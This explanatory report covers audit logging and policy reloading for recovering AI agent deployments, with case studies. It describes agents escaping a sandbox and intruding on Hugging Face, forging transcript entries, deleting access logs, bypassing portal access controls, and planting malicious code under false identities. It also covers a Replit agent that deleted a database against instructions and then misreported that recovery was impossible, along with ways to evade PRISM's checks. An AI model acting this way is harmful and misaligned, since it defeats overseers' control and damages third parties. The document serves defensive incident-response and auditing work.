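# Verifying audit logs and reloading policy to recover AI agent deployments

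## What it means to recover a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are programs that let it act on files, networks and services. People use agents for tasks such as answering mail, running code and filling in web forms, often with nobody watching. When an agent does harm or an attacker gains control of it, its operators have to find out what it did, prevent a repeat and return the agent to service.

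Recovering a deployed AI agent depends largely on two mechanisms, an audit log and a policy that can be reloaded. The audit log is an ordered record of the agent's actions, the decisions made on them and the changes to its rules, kept in a form that lets operators check whether anyone has altered it. The policy is a set of machine-readable rules on what an agent may do and under what conditions, which operators can replace without restarting the agents (a "hot reload"). *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) groups the two under the name "operational recoverability" and reports some early measurements.

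### From a user's message to a tool result

OpenClaw, the software that PRISM protects, uses a long-running program called the gateway to connect a language model to its owner's chat accounts and computer. Suppose the owner sends a message asking the agent to read a web page and save a summary in a notes file. The steps below follow *Agent loop*, part of OpenClaw's documentation.

1. The gateway accepts the message, works out which session (running conversation) it belongs to and gives the run an identifier.
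2. It assembles the prompt from OpenClaw's base instructions, descriptions of the agent's skills, files of standing context and the session so far.
3. The model outputs a tool call, a request to run one tool with given arguments. Here the tool fetches the web page.
4. Before the tool runs, the gateway hands the call to any plugin registered at a point named `before_tool_call`. A plugin can block the call, and no lower-priority plugin can undo the block.
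5. If nothing blocks the call, the tool runs. Plugins can then inspect the result, and change it before the gateway writes it to the session's transcript.
6. The result goes back to the model, which outputs either another tool call (to write the notes file) or the reply.

The enforcement point is the component outside the model that checks each action against the policy before the action runs. In this deployment, it is the plugin at step 4. The policy is stored in files on the gateway's machine. The gateway watches its main configuration file and applies most edits without a restart, according to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*.

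As the loop runs, the gateway records the start and end of each tool call in the audit log. OpenClaw's built-in log holds identities, order, actions and outcomes but, according to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, never tool arguments, results or web addresses. In the example above, an investigator could see from the log that the agent successfully ran a fetch, but would have to look for the address in the separate session transcript.

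Writing the rules into the prompt is simpler than using an enforcement point but less secure, because the model takes in its rules and everything else it reads as one stream of text. A hostile web page can therefore carry an instruction to ignore the rules (a "prompt injection"). Polyakov, speaking for a security add-on called SecureClaw, makes this argument in Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* (2026). He has a product to promote, but OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports the same view, advising operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance. Docker builds similar hooks into its own agent product and lists blocking dangerous operations and logging every tool call among their uses.

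In this layout, the gateway, the policy and the log can all sit on one machine where the agent can run commands. OpenClaw by default lets the agent run shell commands on the gateway's machine without asking for approval, and its developers treat anyone who can modify the gateway's configuration directory as a trusted operator. An attacker who steers the agent into editing that directory may therefore gain an operator's powers, and may also be able to edit the log. After an incident, the operator can't assume the log is unaltered.

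### Hashes, HMACs and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. An operator who has saved a file's fingerprint can later check whether the file has changed by computing the fingerprint again and comparing the two.

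A hash chain does this record by record. Each fingerprint covers the record and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. Editing record 40 changes $h_{40}$ and every fingerprint after it.

Computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who edits one record in a hash-chained log can recompute the hashes from that point on and leave a log that looks sound. An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) adds a secret key to the calculation, so that only holders of the key can compute or check the value. Because checking and forging require the same key, an auditor who can verify such a log could also have written it.

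A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone may hold the public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. HMACs are enough for an operator that checks its own log. Signatures are better when a customer or regulator has to check the log without relying on the operator's word about who held the key.

These techniques make a log tamper-evident, which means that anyone who checks it can detect later changes. Hashing cannot make a log tamper-proof, or impossible to change, because an attacker can still delete the file. A fingerprint or valid signature also doesn't show that a record was true when it was written.

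### The phases of incident response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, the widely used incident guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It replaced a 2012 version that presented incident response as a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that fed back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues dropped the cycle because it suited a time when incidents were rare and most were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

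The new model has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover deal with incidents. Containment and eradication are now part of Respond, along with analysis of what happened. The guidance takes its definition of an incident from US federal law, and that definition also covers violations of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies. On a plain reading, an agent that oversteps its policy has caused an incident even if no attacker was involved.

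Nelson and colleagues wrote about computing systems in general, so the two right-hand columns of this table are inferred from their descriptions of each phase.

| Phase | What responders do | Log verification | Policy reload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitor systems; declare an incident when events meet set criteria | A failed check can itself reveal an incident | No role |
| Analysis (under Respond) | Establish the sequence of events and the root cause; preserve the evidence | Main use: tests whether the record is intact | No role |
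| Containment (under Respond) | Keep the incident from spreading | Supports the search for affected agents | Main use: removes a tool or destination from running agents |
| Eradication (under Respond) | Remove entry points and anything the attacker left behind | Supports the search for both | Closes the entry points that a rule can close |
| Recovery | Restore service and confirm normal operation | Tests the record of what restored agents do | Sets the rules under which agents return |

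During containment, operators can reload a policy to impose a narrow restriction, such as forbidding one tool, while the rest of the agents' work continues. The usual alternative, stopping the gateway, halts every agent behind it. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* has operators do this first, then cut off outside access, replace passwords and keys, and read the logs, transcripts and recent configuration changes. It has no step for checking whether those logs are intact. Reloading a policy makes sense only while operators still trust the enforcement point. If they don't, stopping the gateway is the right first step.

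Nelson and colleagues count disabling breached accounts and removing an attacker's footholds as part of eradication, but reloading a policy that governs tool calls does neither. After the reload, a stolen password still works from the attacker's own computer, and malicious text that the agent read earlier may still be in its session transcript, where it can enter the next prompt.

They also suggest judging a containment measure by how long it is meant to last, which might be hours for an emergency workaround and perhaps two weeks for a temporary one. A policy that an operator writes in the first hour is an emergency workaround. They want operators to fix the root cause and check that the restoration worked before they put a restored system back into production.

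### How agents complicate the work

Agents can make hundreds of API calls (requests to other software) within seconds, too many for anyone to reconstruct by hand, according to a guide to agent incidents from the trade publication SC Media. At that pace, a corrective policy that takes a minute to reach every agent could arrive thousands of calls late, though the guide gives no measurements of agents' speed. Plenty of ordinary software is just as fast, but it mostly repeats operations that a programmer chose in advance, whereas an agent may use its owner's credentials to carry out a sequence that nobody anticipated.

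Context matters more when investigating an agent's failure than a conventional program's. When a conventional program fails, engineers usually try to reproduce the fault, patch the code and run the same input again. An agent's next action depends on everything in its prompt, including old messages and tool results. Li notes that hostile instructions can arrive in a tool result long after the user's message has passed inspection, and that an attack can build up over several turns without any single step looking decisive. SC Media lists truncation as another cause of problems, in which a conversation grows longer than the model can take in and the safety instructions get cut.

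An agent can therefore behave well one day and badly the next under the same policy, and a later rerun may not reproduce the problem, so operators need a record made at the time. They also need a fix that restricts the agent's actions directly, because the attack may fail in one retest and still succeed in the next conversation.

If an operator asks an agent what it did, the agent will answer fluently, but the answer is more model output, generated from a context that an attacker may have helped to fill, and nothing ties it to the tool calls that ran. SC Media gives a similar warning about the reasoning summaries that some AI products display, because nobody has verified how faithfully they reflect the model's computation. Its guide instead recommends a "decision trace" that records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. A gateway can record this trace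 without relying on the model's own account. The same guide later calls for logs of why the agent made each decision, which is hard to reconcile with its warning about reasoning summaries.

### OpenClaw PRISM

PRISM is Frank Li's attempt, at UNSW Sydney, to add these controls to OpenClaw without changing OpenClaw's code. Its core is a plugin inside the gateway process, attached at ten points. Most of them lie between the arrival of a message and the sending of a reply; the others cover the start of a sub-agent (a helper agent that the first one launches), the end of a session and the start of the gateway. At `before_tool_call` the plugin can reject disguised shell commands, addresses on private networks and access to protected files. Four helper programs are optional:

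- a scanner that classifies suspicious tool results, with a second language model if one is available;
- a proxy that applies policy to the tool calls routed through it;
- a dashboard where operators read the log and edit the policy;
- a monitor that watches selected control files for changes.

The plugin also keeps a risk score for each session, which rises with suspicious content and expires after a time. As the score rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, then stops the agent from starting sub-agents. Whether a given call went through depends on the score at that moment as well as on the written policy, so an investigator can't explain the decision from the policy file alone.

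PRISM's audit log combines a hash chain with HMACs and periodic anchors, which are saved copies of the newest fingerprint for later checks. Li claims no new cryptography and describes the result as tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. PRISM is designed to continue enforcement when log entries fail to be delivered, which maintains protection during a fault. This matters for recovery because it seems that an action could then leave no entry, and the chain would still verify.

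For the policy, PRISM offers hot reload and an "allow workflow", through which an operator reviews a blocked action and grants an exception.

The last of the five research questions in Li's evaluation asks whether the system supports practical recovery through audit verification, policy hot-reload and allow workflows. This is the closest the paper comes to defining operational recoverability. Li plans to report audit verification success, reload latency and "recovery trace quality", but gives no scale for the last of these. The published timings are preliminary and cover only verification and reload.

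This definition is narrower than NIST's definition of recovery. It doesn't require checking whether the new policy was the right one or whether the root cause is gone. A deployment could verify its log, reload its policy in a millisecond and return to service with the original vulnerability still present.

The threat model sets a further limit. Li considers attackers who message the agent, plant instructions in web pages or other content it reads, or steer its output towards untrusted destinations. Li also considers a local attacker who can edit some files on the machine, including control files and the evidence trail. The model excludes poisoned models, attacks on the kernel or hardware, supply-chain attacks outside PRISM's own deployment, and full compromise of the host. PRISM assumes that the gateway process and the machine under it keep a baseline of integrity.

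The host exclusion is the one that matters most after an incident. An intruder who can edit the log but can't read the HMAC key leaves a break that a check can detect. An intruder with full control of the machine can read the key, write a new log that verifies and switch off the plugin. A hijacked agent with shell access could also forge the log if its commands run under an account that can read the key. PRISM's file protection doesn't guarantee that the key is safe, because it compares path names without resolving symbolic links, so a protected file may be reachable under another name. Before operators rely on such a log, they need evidence from outside the machine that the host was not compromised, such as a copy of an earlier fingerprint that the intruder could not reach.

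## What recent agent incidents show about records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no direct internet access. They escaped through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and then reached Hugging Face's production systems. This was an evaluation with some safeguards switched off, so it differs from an ordinary deployment. The investigators still had to work out from records what the agents did, as any operator does after an incident.

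### Who held the records of the Hugging Face intrusion

No single organisation had a full set.

| Record | Who held it | What it showed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alerts and server data | Hugging Face | Systems reached, credentials taken | Which company's agents were responsible |
| The agents' logs on an outside code sandbox | A third party, until Hugging Face recovered them | About 17,600 actions | Any action Hugging Face could not recover |
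| Agent transcripts | OpenAI | Commands, results and the model's written reasoning | Times of individual actions; some activity lost in resets |
| Messages between agents, stored in Artifactory | OpenAI | How the agents divided the work | Messages sent by other routes |
| Files the agents stored on an outside account | A storage service | Stolen Hugging Face credentials | The actions that produced them |

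Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. Staff ran AI analysis agents over it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the days they would normally have expected. Their first attempt had failed because commercial AI providers' safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

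Hugging Face followed this with a technical timeline on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the extract skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. This appears to be the outside sandbox that Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, describes as the agents' base, where they could run commands as administrator. If so, the agents could have deleted the most detailed record available to Hugging Face, because it was on a machine they controlled.

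The total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. It also includes work done before the agents ran any commands on Hugging Face's servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day: 3,779 actions on 9 July, when the agents were escaping the sandbox and setting up their base, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 on the following days.

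When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. By early August, the only customer content found to have been accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the hacking tests, along with operational metadata about search queries (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Such findings can change as more records turn up. OpenAI also revised its description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that organisations should date such corrections so that readers can see what each organisation knew and when.

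Hugging Face's records were much better at showing what happened than who did it or why. Its timeline describes the intruder as one autonomous agent, driven by a combination of OpenAI models. Using OpenAI's transcripts, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. After the timeline came out, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

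### How long it took to identify OpenAI's agents

These dates come mainly from OpenAI's own technical report:

- **27 June.** A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents that are using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
- **5 July.** After Artifactory fails, responders find that agents have gained administrator access to it. They take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials. Hacking tests resume two days later.
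- **11 July.** Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time.
- **13 July.** Hugging Face cuts off their access.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July.** Another alert leads OpenAI to unusual activity by ExploitGym agents. Nothing yet connects it to Hugging Face.
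- **20 July.** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account, and makes the connection.

The link to OpenAI therefore emerged nine days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers and four days after the public disclosure. The decisive evidence was a match between the two companies' records. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

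OpenAI's responders knew about the message board two weeks before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp its significance, so a missing log doesn't explain most of the delay. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Hugging Face may have had a smaller problem of the same kind. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

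### What investigators could not recover

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls.

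Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Container resets caused some of these gaps by returning an agent's working environment to an earlier state and wiping the latest part of its transcript. Some transcripts also seem to have stopped early, and METR couldn't explain why a large group of agents ended at about the same moment on 12 July. To measure the gaps, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This figure doesn't cover files that agents exchanged through outside services, although METR thinks those made up a small minority of the communication.

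Because of the volume of evidence, METR relied on AI agents to read most of it, and the agents made errors. They missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Hugging Face's analysis used the same general method, so its speed is not evidence of accuracy.

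### Services Australia and the UK AI Security Institute

Another OpenAI agent, researching government spending on medicines, got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, this happened on 18 June 2026, but Services Australia, the affected agency, did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. The agency depended on someone else to read a record of the activity and report it. The article blames the delay on nobody bringing the activity to light quickly, but it doesn't say when OpenAI discovered it, so the 84 days may include both slow detection and slow notification.

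The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster. In one of its tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team contained the incident within an hour, though it is unclear whether the hour began with the agent's first step or with the alert.

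The useful record here was of network traffic, which AISI could read without asking anyone or interpreting the agent's reasoning. Two incidents are too few to show that this kind of monitoring is generally faster. AISI was also watching a test, where staff expect problems, while the Australian agency had no reason to know that an AI agent was visiting its portal.

### A deleted database and a wrong account of the damage

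In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin described the episode in public posts as it unfolded. He had told the agent to make no further changes. Afterward, the agent wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it restored the data.

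The agent correctly reported that the database was gone, but it wrongly said he couldn't get it back, which was what he most needed to know about. An operator who had believed it might have started rebuilding the data by hand, or overwritten the copy needed for the rollback. The database could be restored from versions the platform had stored. An operator in this position should test restoration from backups directly, whatever the agent says.

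### Records never made, lost or altered

These incidents involve three different failures, and tamper-evidence helps mainly with alteration.

Sometimes the necessary information was never recorded. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same Artifactory credential, so the credential alone could not identify which agent had made a request. Hash-chaining Artifactory's log would not have resolved this ambiguity. The remedy is to decide in advance what each record must contain.

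Other records were lost or unavailable to the people who needed them. Container resets destroyed parts of the transcripts. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's transcripts, and OpenAI had no access to Hugging Face's logs until the two companies compared notes. Tamper-evidence would have helped only partly with the resets. If someone had saved a recent fingerprint outside the container, a later check would have revealed that entries were missing, but it could not have restored them. Tamper-evidence also doesn't give one organisation access to another's logs.

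The agents in the Hugging Face attack also tried to alter records. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They expected the test's scorer to read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. In the cases METR saw, they reasoned about fooling this scorer, not human investigators.

Some of them succeeded in creating false entries. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, METR found tool calls where the transcript showed one command but the agent had caused a different one to run. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but its automated search missed some, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot.

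OpenAI's more reassuring report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI and METR may define tampering differently. If the logging system stored a false output exactly as it received it, the log would still pass a hash-chain check because nobody altered it afterwards. Detecting the false entry requires a second record made somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on the machine that runs the commands.

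METR found no case in which an agent edited or deleted a stored entry. Some agents changed log files inside their own containers, but investigators didn't use those files as transcripts. Others tried to edit or delete entries on the message board, and METR saw none succeed. It couldn't rule out that some had, partly because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems it ran on. A hash chain, with a fingerprint saved elsewhere before agents gained that access, would have let METR test whether anyone had changed the earlier entries, instead of judging it unlikely.

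One report, from a separate set of events, describes agents removing records after the fact. The forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI agents had collected data from 55 government and institutional websites through Urlquery, a service that scans web pages for malware. The agents then deleted the access logs or made them inaccessible, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which cites the Financial Times. The firm could not establish whether this was deliberate concealment or a side effect of the limits placed on the agents during a test, but in either case an auditor can't use the logs.

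### Why more audits can lead to more concealment

In the economics working paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) start from the agents' attempts to fool a scorer. They ask when random audits will make an agent that can hide its actions prefer authorised behaviour.

In the model, the agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation. If it violates, it also chooses how much to conceal, and concealment directly reduces its payoff. The provider, the company that trains the agent, commits to a probability of auditing and to a sanction, which for an AI agent is a penalty in its training objective. The agent knows these rules and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff.

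In simplified notation, let $g$ be the gain from a violation, $c$ the level of concealment, $k(c)$ its cost, $a$ the probability of an audit, $d(c)$ the chance that an audit finds the evidence, and $S$ the sanction. The agent's expected payoff from violating, compared with behaving, is

$$g - k(c) - a\,S\,d(c)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a violation is worth 10 to an agent and the sanction is 100. An audit catches an open violation 80% of the time. Hiding the violation reduces the agent's payoff by 4 and lowers the chance of being caught to 10%.

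| Audit probability | Payoff if open | Payoff if hidden | Agent's best choice | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 5.5 | Violate openly | 4% |
| 20% | −6 | 4 | Violate and hide | 2% |
| Above 60% | Below −38 | Below 0 | Behave | No violation |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% makes hiding worthwhile, and the share of violations caught halves. An operator who looked only at the number of detections would think the agent's behaviour had improved. In Gans and Holden's model, stronger auditing deters some agents altogether, but those that still commit violations conceal more, so the share of their violations that is caught can fall. Gans and Holden don't claim that this always happens.

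To deter the agent completely, the audit probability has to be high enough to make every level of concealment unprofitable:

$$a \ge \frac{1}{S}\,\max_c \frac{g - k(c)}{d(c)}$$

A larger sanction lowers the required audit rate. With a sanction of 1,000 in the example, auditing 6% of the time would be enough. But if the agent could erase the evidence entirely for the same cost of 4, $d(c)$ would be zero. The agent would then gain 6 from the hidden violation however often the provider audited, and no sanction would change that. This is why durable evidence matters so much in the model.

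Rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't find out in advance whether an audit is coming, and the provider can impose a sanction larger than the loss of the task's reward. Where evidence can disappear, Gans and Holden recommend making concealment harder or violations less rewarding, for instance by giving credit to an agent that stops when it can't finish a task properly.

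In the July incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents got no credit for stopping, and the worst penalty they expected was losing a reward they weren't going to get anyway. In the model, an agent in that position never does worse by trying to cheat, provided that the attempt has no drawback of its own.

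Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the tampering attempts that investigators observed. They attribute the failure to the small sanction and to the scoring method, which agents could learn about because it was fixed in advance. On their reading, protecting the logs better would not by itself have prevented the attack.

The paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed, and Gans and Holden ran no experiment on real agents. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, from Market Business News, points out that the paper's assumptions don't prove that deployed agents behave this way. A trained model may not weigh a penalty as the equations require, and Gans and Holden note that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its actions. Most operators also use models that another company trained, so they can't set the sanction,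 but they can decide where the log is stored and whether the agent has permission to change it.

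## What the log must record

A company's support agent looks up customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the message disclosed information it shouldn't have. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this case to show that an investigator has to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. An investigator can work this out from a log only if its designers chose the right details to record in advance, because later analysis can't recover a detail that the system never captured and that left no trace elsewhere.

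### A sample record

A gateway could write a record like this one for the email (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "record": 48213,
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:07:31.482Z",
  "run": "run-7f3a",
  "chain": ["user:ortiz", "agent:support",
            "agent:mail-helper", "skill:send-mail@2.3.1"],
  "versions": {"model": "m-2026-08", "prompt": "p-112", "tools": "t-58"},
  "tool": "email.send",
  "arguments": {
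    "to": "accounts@customer.example",
    "subject": "September invoice",
    "body": "vault:9c1e",
    "credential": "mail-key-07"
  },
  "data_class": "customer-confidential",
  "policy": {"version": 41, "fingerprint": "b7d2...", "rule": "external-mail"},
  "decision": "allow",
  "approval": {"id": "apr-310", "by": "user:lind",
               "time": "2026-10-05T14:06:58Z", "call": "e04a..."},
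  "attempt": 2,
  "retry_of": 48197,
  "result": {"status": "sent", "message_id": "msg-88102"}
}
```

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| `record`, `time` | When did this happen, and in what order? |
| `run` | Which task did it belong to? |
| `chain` | Who started the task, and which agents and skills did it pass through? |
| `versions` | Which model, instructions and tools did the agent have? |
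| `tool`, `arguments` | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| `data_class` | How sensitive was the data? |
| `policy` | Which rules were in force, and which one applied? |
| `decision` | Did the enforcement point allow, block or hold the call? |
| `approval` | Who approved the call, when, and what did they see? |
| `attempt`, `retry_of` | Had the agent already tried this? |
| `result` | Did the action take effect, and what came back? |

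In Nian and colleagues' version, a policy check blocked the first email the agent tried to send. The agent then changed the text and got a person's approval. If the log held only the final send, an investigator couldn't tell that an earlier attempt had been blocked. Here the `retry_of` field points to record 48197, which contains the block.

The `chain` field works only if each agent has its own identity. OpenAI's investigators didn't have separate identities to work with in July, because many agents shared one credential. The `policy` field includes a fingerprint as well as a number because someone might edit the file without changing the number. In a system like PRISM, where decisions also depend on a session's risk score, the record must include that score too. The `call` value under `approval` is a fingerprint of the exact request the approver saw. Without it, an agent could get approval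 for one message and send another.

A gateway should log the decision before the tool runs and the result afterward, as two entries with a shared identifier. If it waits for the result before writing anything and crashes mid-call, the email may go out with no entry in the log. The sample combines the two entries for ease of reading.

### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues describe the outcome of an audit as a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the log, which they call a dimension, and they give each dimension two metrics.

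| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action Coverage Rate: share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log. Record Fidelity: average share of the necessary fields present for each logged action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle Phase Coverage: share of phases (approvals, retries, handovers) that appear. Gap Burden: total steps or time missing |
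| Policy checkability | Can I decide whether it complied? | Structural Policy Decidability Rate: share of rules the auditor can decide from the log. Audit Detection Latency: time from a violation until the log reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution Completeness: share of actions with the whole chain. Attribution Chain Depth: average number of links recovered |
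| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the record? | Integrity Strength: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed. Verification Cost: time to check the whole log |

Each dimension has two metrics because a log can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls, the log contains nine of them, and each entry holds three of the five fields an investigator needs. Action coverage is 90%, but record fidelity is 60%. OpenClaw's built-in log could cover every tool call and still have low fidelity, since it leaves out arguments and results. Similarly, a log that captures 90% of phases might be missing one step or a thousand, and Gap Burden distinguishes the two cases.

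An execution counts as auditable when seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that the operator sets for the deployment. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how good or how burdensome the audit is. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing the thresholds. Several metrics also need a count of everything the agent did, which the operator can't get from the log under test. That count has to come from a second record or from a rehearsal in which the true sequence of actions is known.

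### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

If a rule lets an agent email an outside address only after a person has approved the message, an auditor checking that rule needs the log to record the tool, the recipient, the time of sending, the approval, and which email the approval was for.

Now suppose the company has logged 10,000 emails with full text, recipients and times, but staff approved them in a chat window that no system recorded. The auditor can't show whether any outside email complied with the rule, and logging more emails in the same way wouldn't help.

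Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that an auditor needs to decide policy $\pi$, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose records could supply them, which here means both the emails and the approvals. Let $\hat F(s)$ be the fields about step $s$ that the auditor can recover from the log. The policy is decidable only if

$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat F(s)$$

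If the approval field is missing from the records of every step in $S_\pi$, the right-hand side can't contain it. The condition then fails, and the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate", which completes the proof. Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable policy. It is useful in practice because it shows that a gap in the design of the record can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains.

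An operator who applies the formula should check each action separately, because the formula pools fields across steps. A single email with a recorded approval would satisfy it even if the other 9,999 had none. The formula can also be too strict. An email to a colleague complies with this rule whether or not anyone approved it, yet the formula makes the policy undecidable if the approval field is missing.

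An empty approval field is also ambiguous, since it could mean that nobody approved the message or that the approval system failed to report. The gateway should look for an approval and write an explicit "none" if it finds nothing. Nian and colleagues leave a similar problem open, because their coverage metric doesn't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

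Before deployment, an operator can list the fields each policy rule needs and check whether a record from the running system contains them. If six of twenty rules depend on approvals and the log has no approval field, the decidability rate can't exceed 70%. This check works only for rules that a machine can evaluate. Nian and colleagues exclude rules such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", where someone has to judge what the text means.

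### Evidence on code, overhead and missing logs

Nian and colleagues first checked whether public agent projects have the basic security that trustworthy records depend on. They used Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it, on six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

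This is indirect evidence about logging, because a tool that accepts unchecked input is insecure but may still leave complete records of its calls. Only 134 of the 617 findings fell into the scanner's highest confidence tier, so they are not all confirmed flaws. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, it automatically classified 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives plugins wide privileges. The scan supports the claim that agent code is often insecure better than any figure for how often logs are inadequate.

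A test of Aegis measured whether keeping good records slows an agent down. Aegis is a firewall that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the call, its output and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would hardly notice this, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

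The 8.3 milliseconds cover extracting the arguments, a network round trip, classifying the call and evaluating the policy. Nian and colleagues don't list signing and storing the record in that breakdown, although in their abstract they present the figure as the time taken by checking with tamper-evident records. The test also ran calls one after another, so it doesn't show how Aegis would perform with hundreds of agents calling at once.

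The last set of experiments tests what an investigator can recover once the logs are gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's word choices. An auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. When four to six agents worked together, the method assigned about 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

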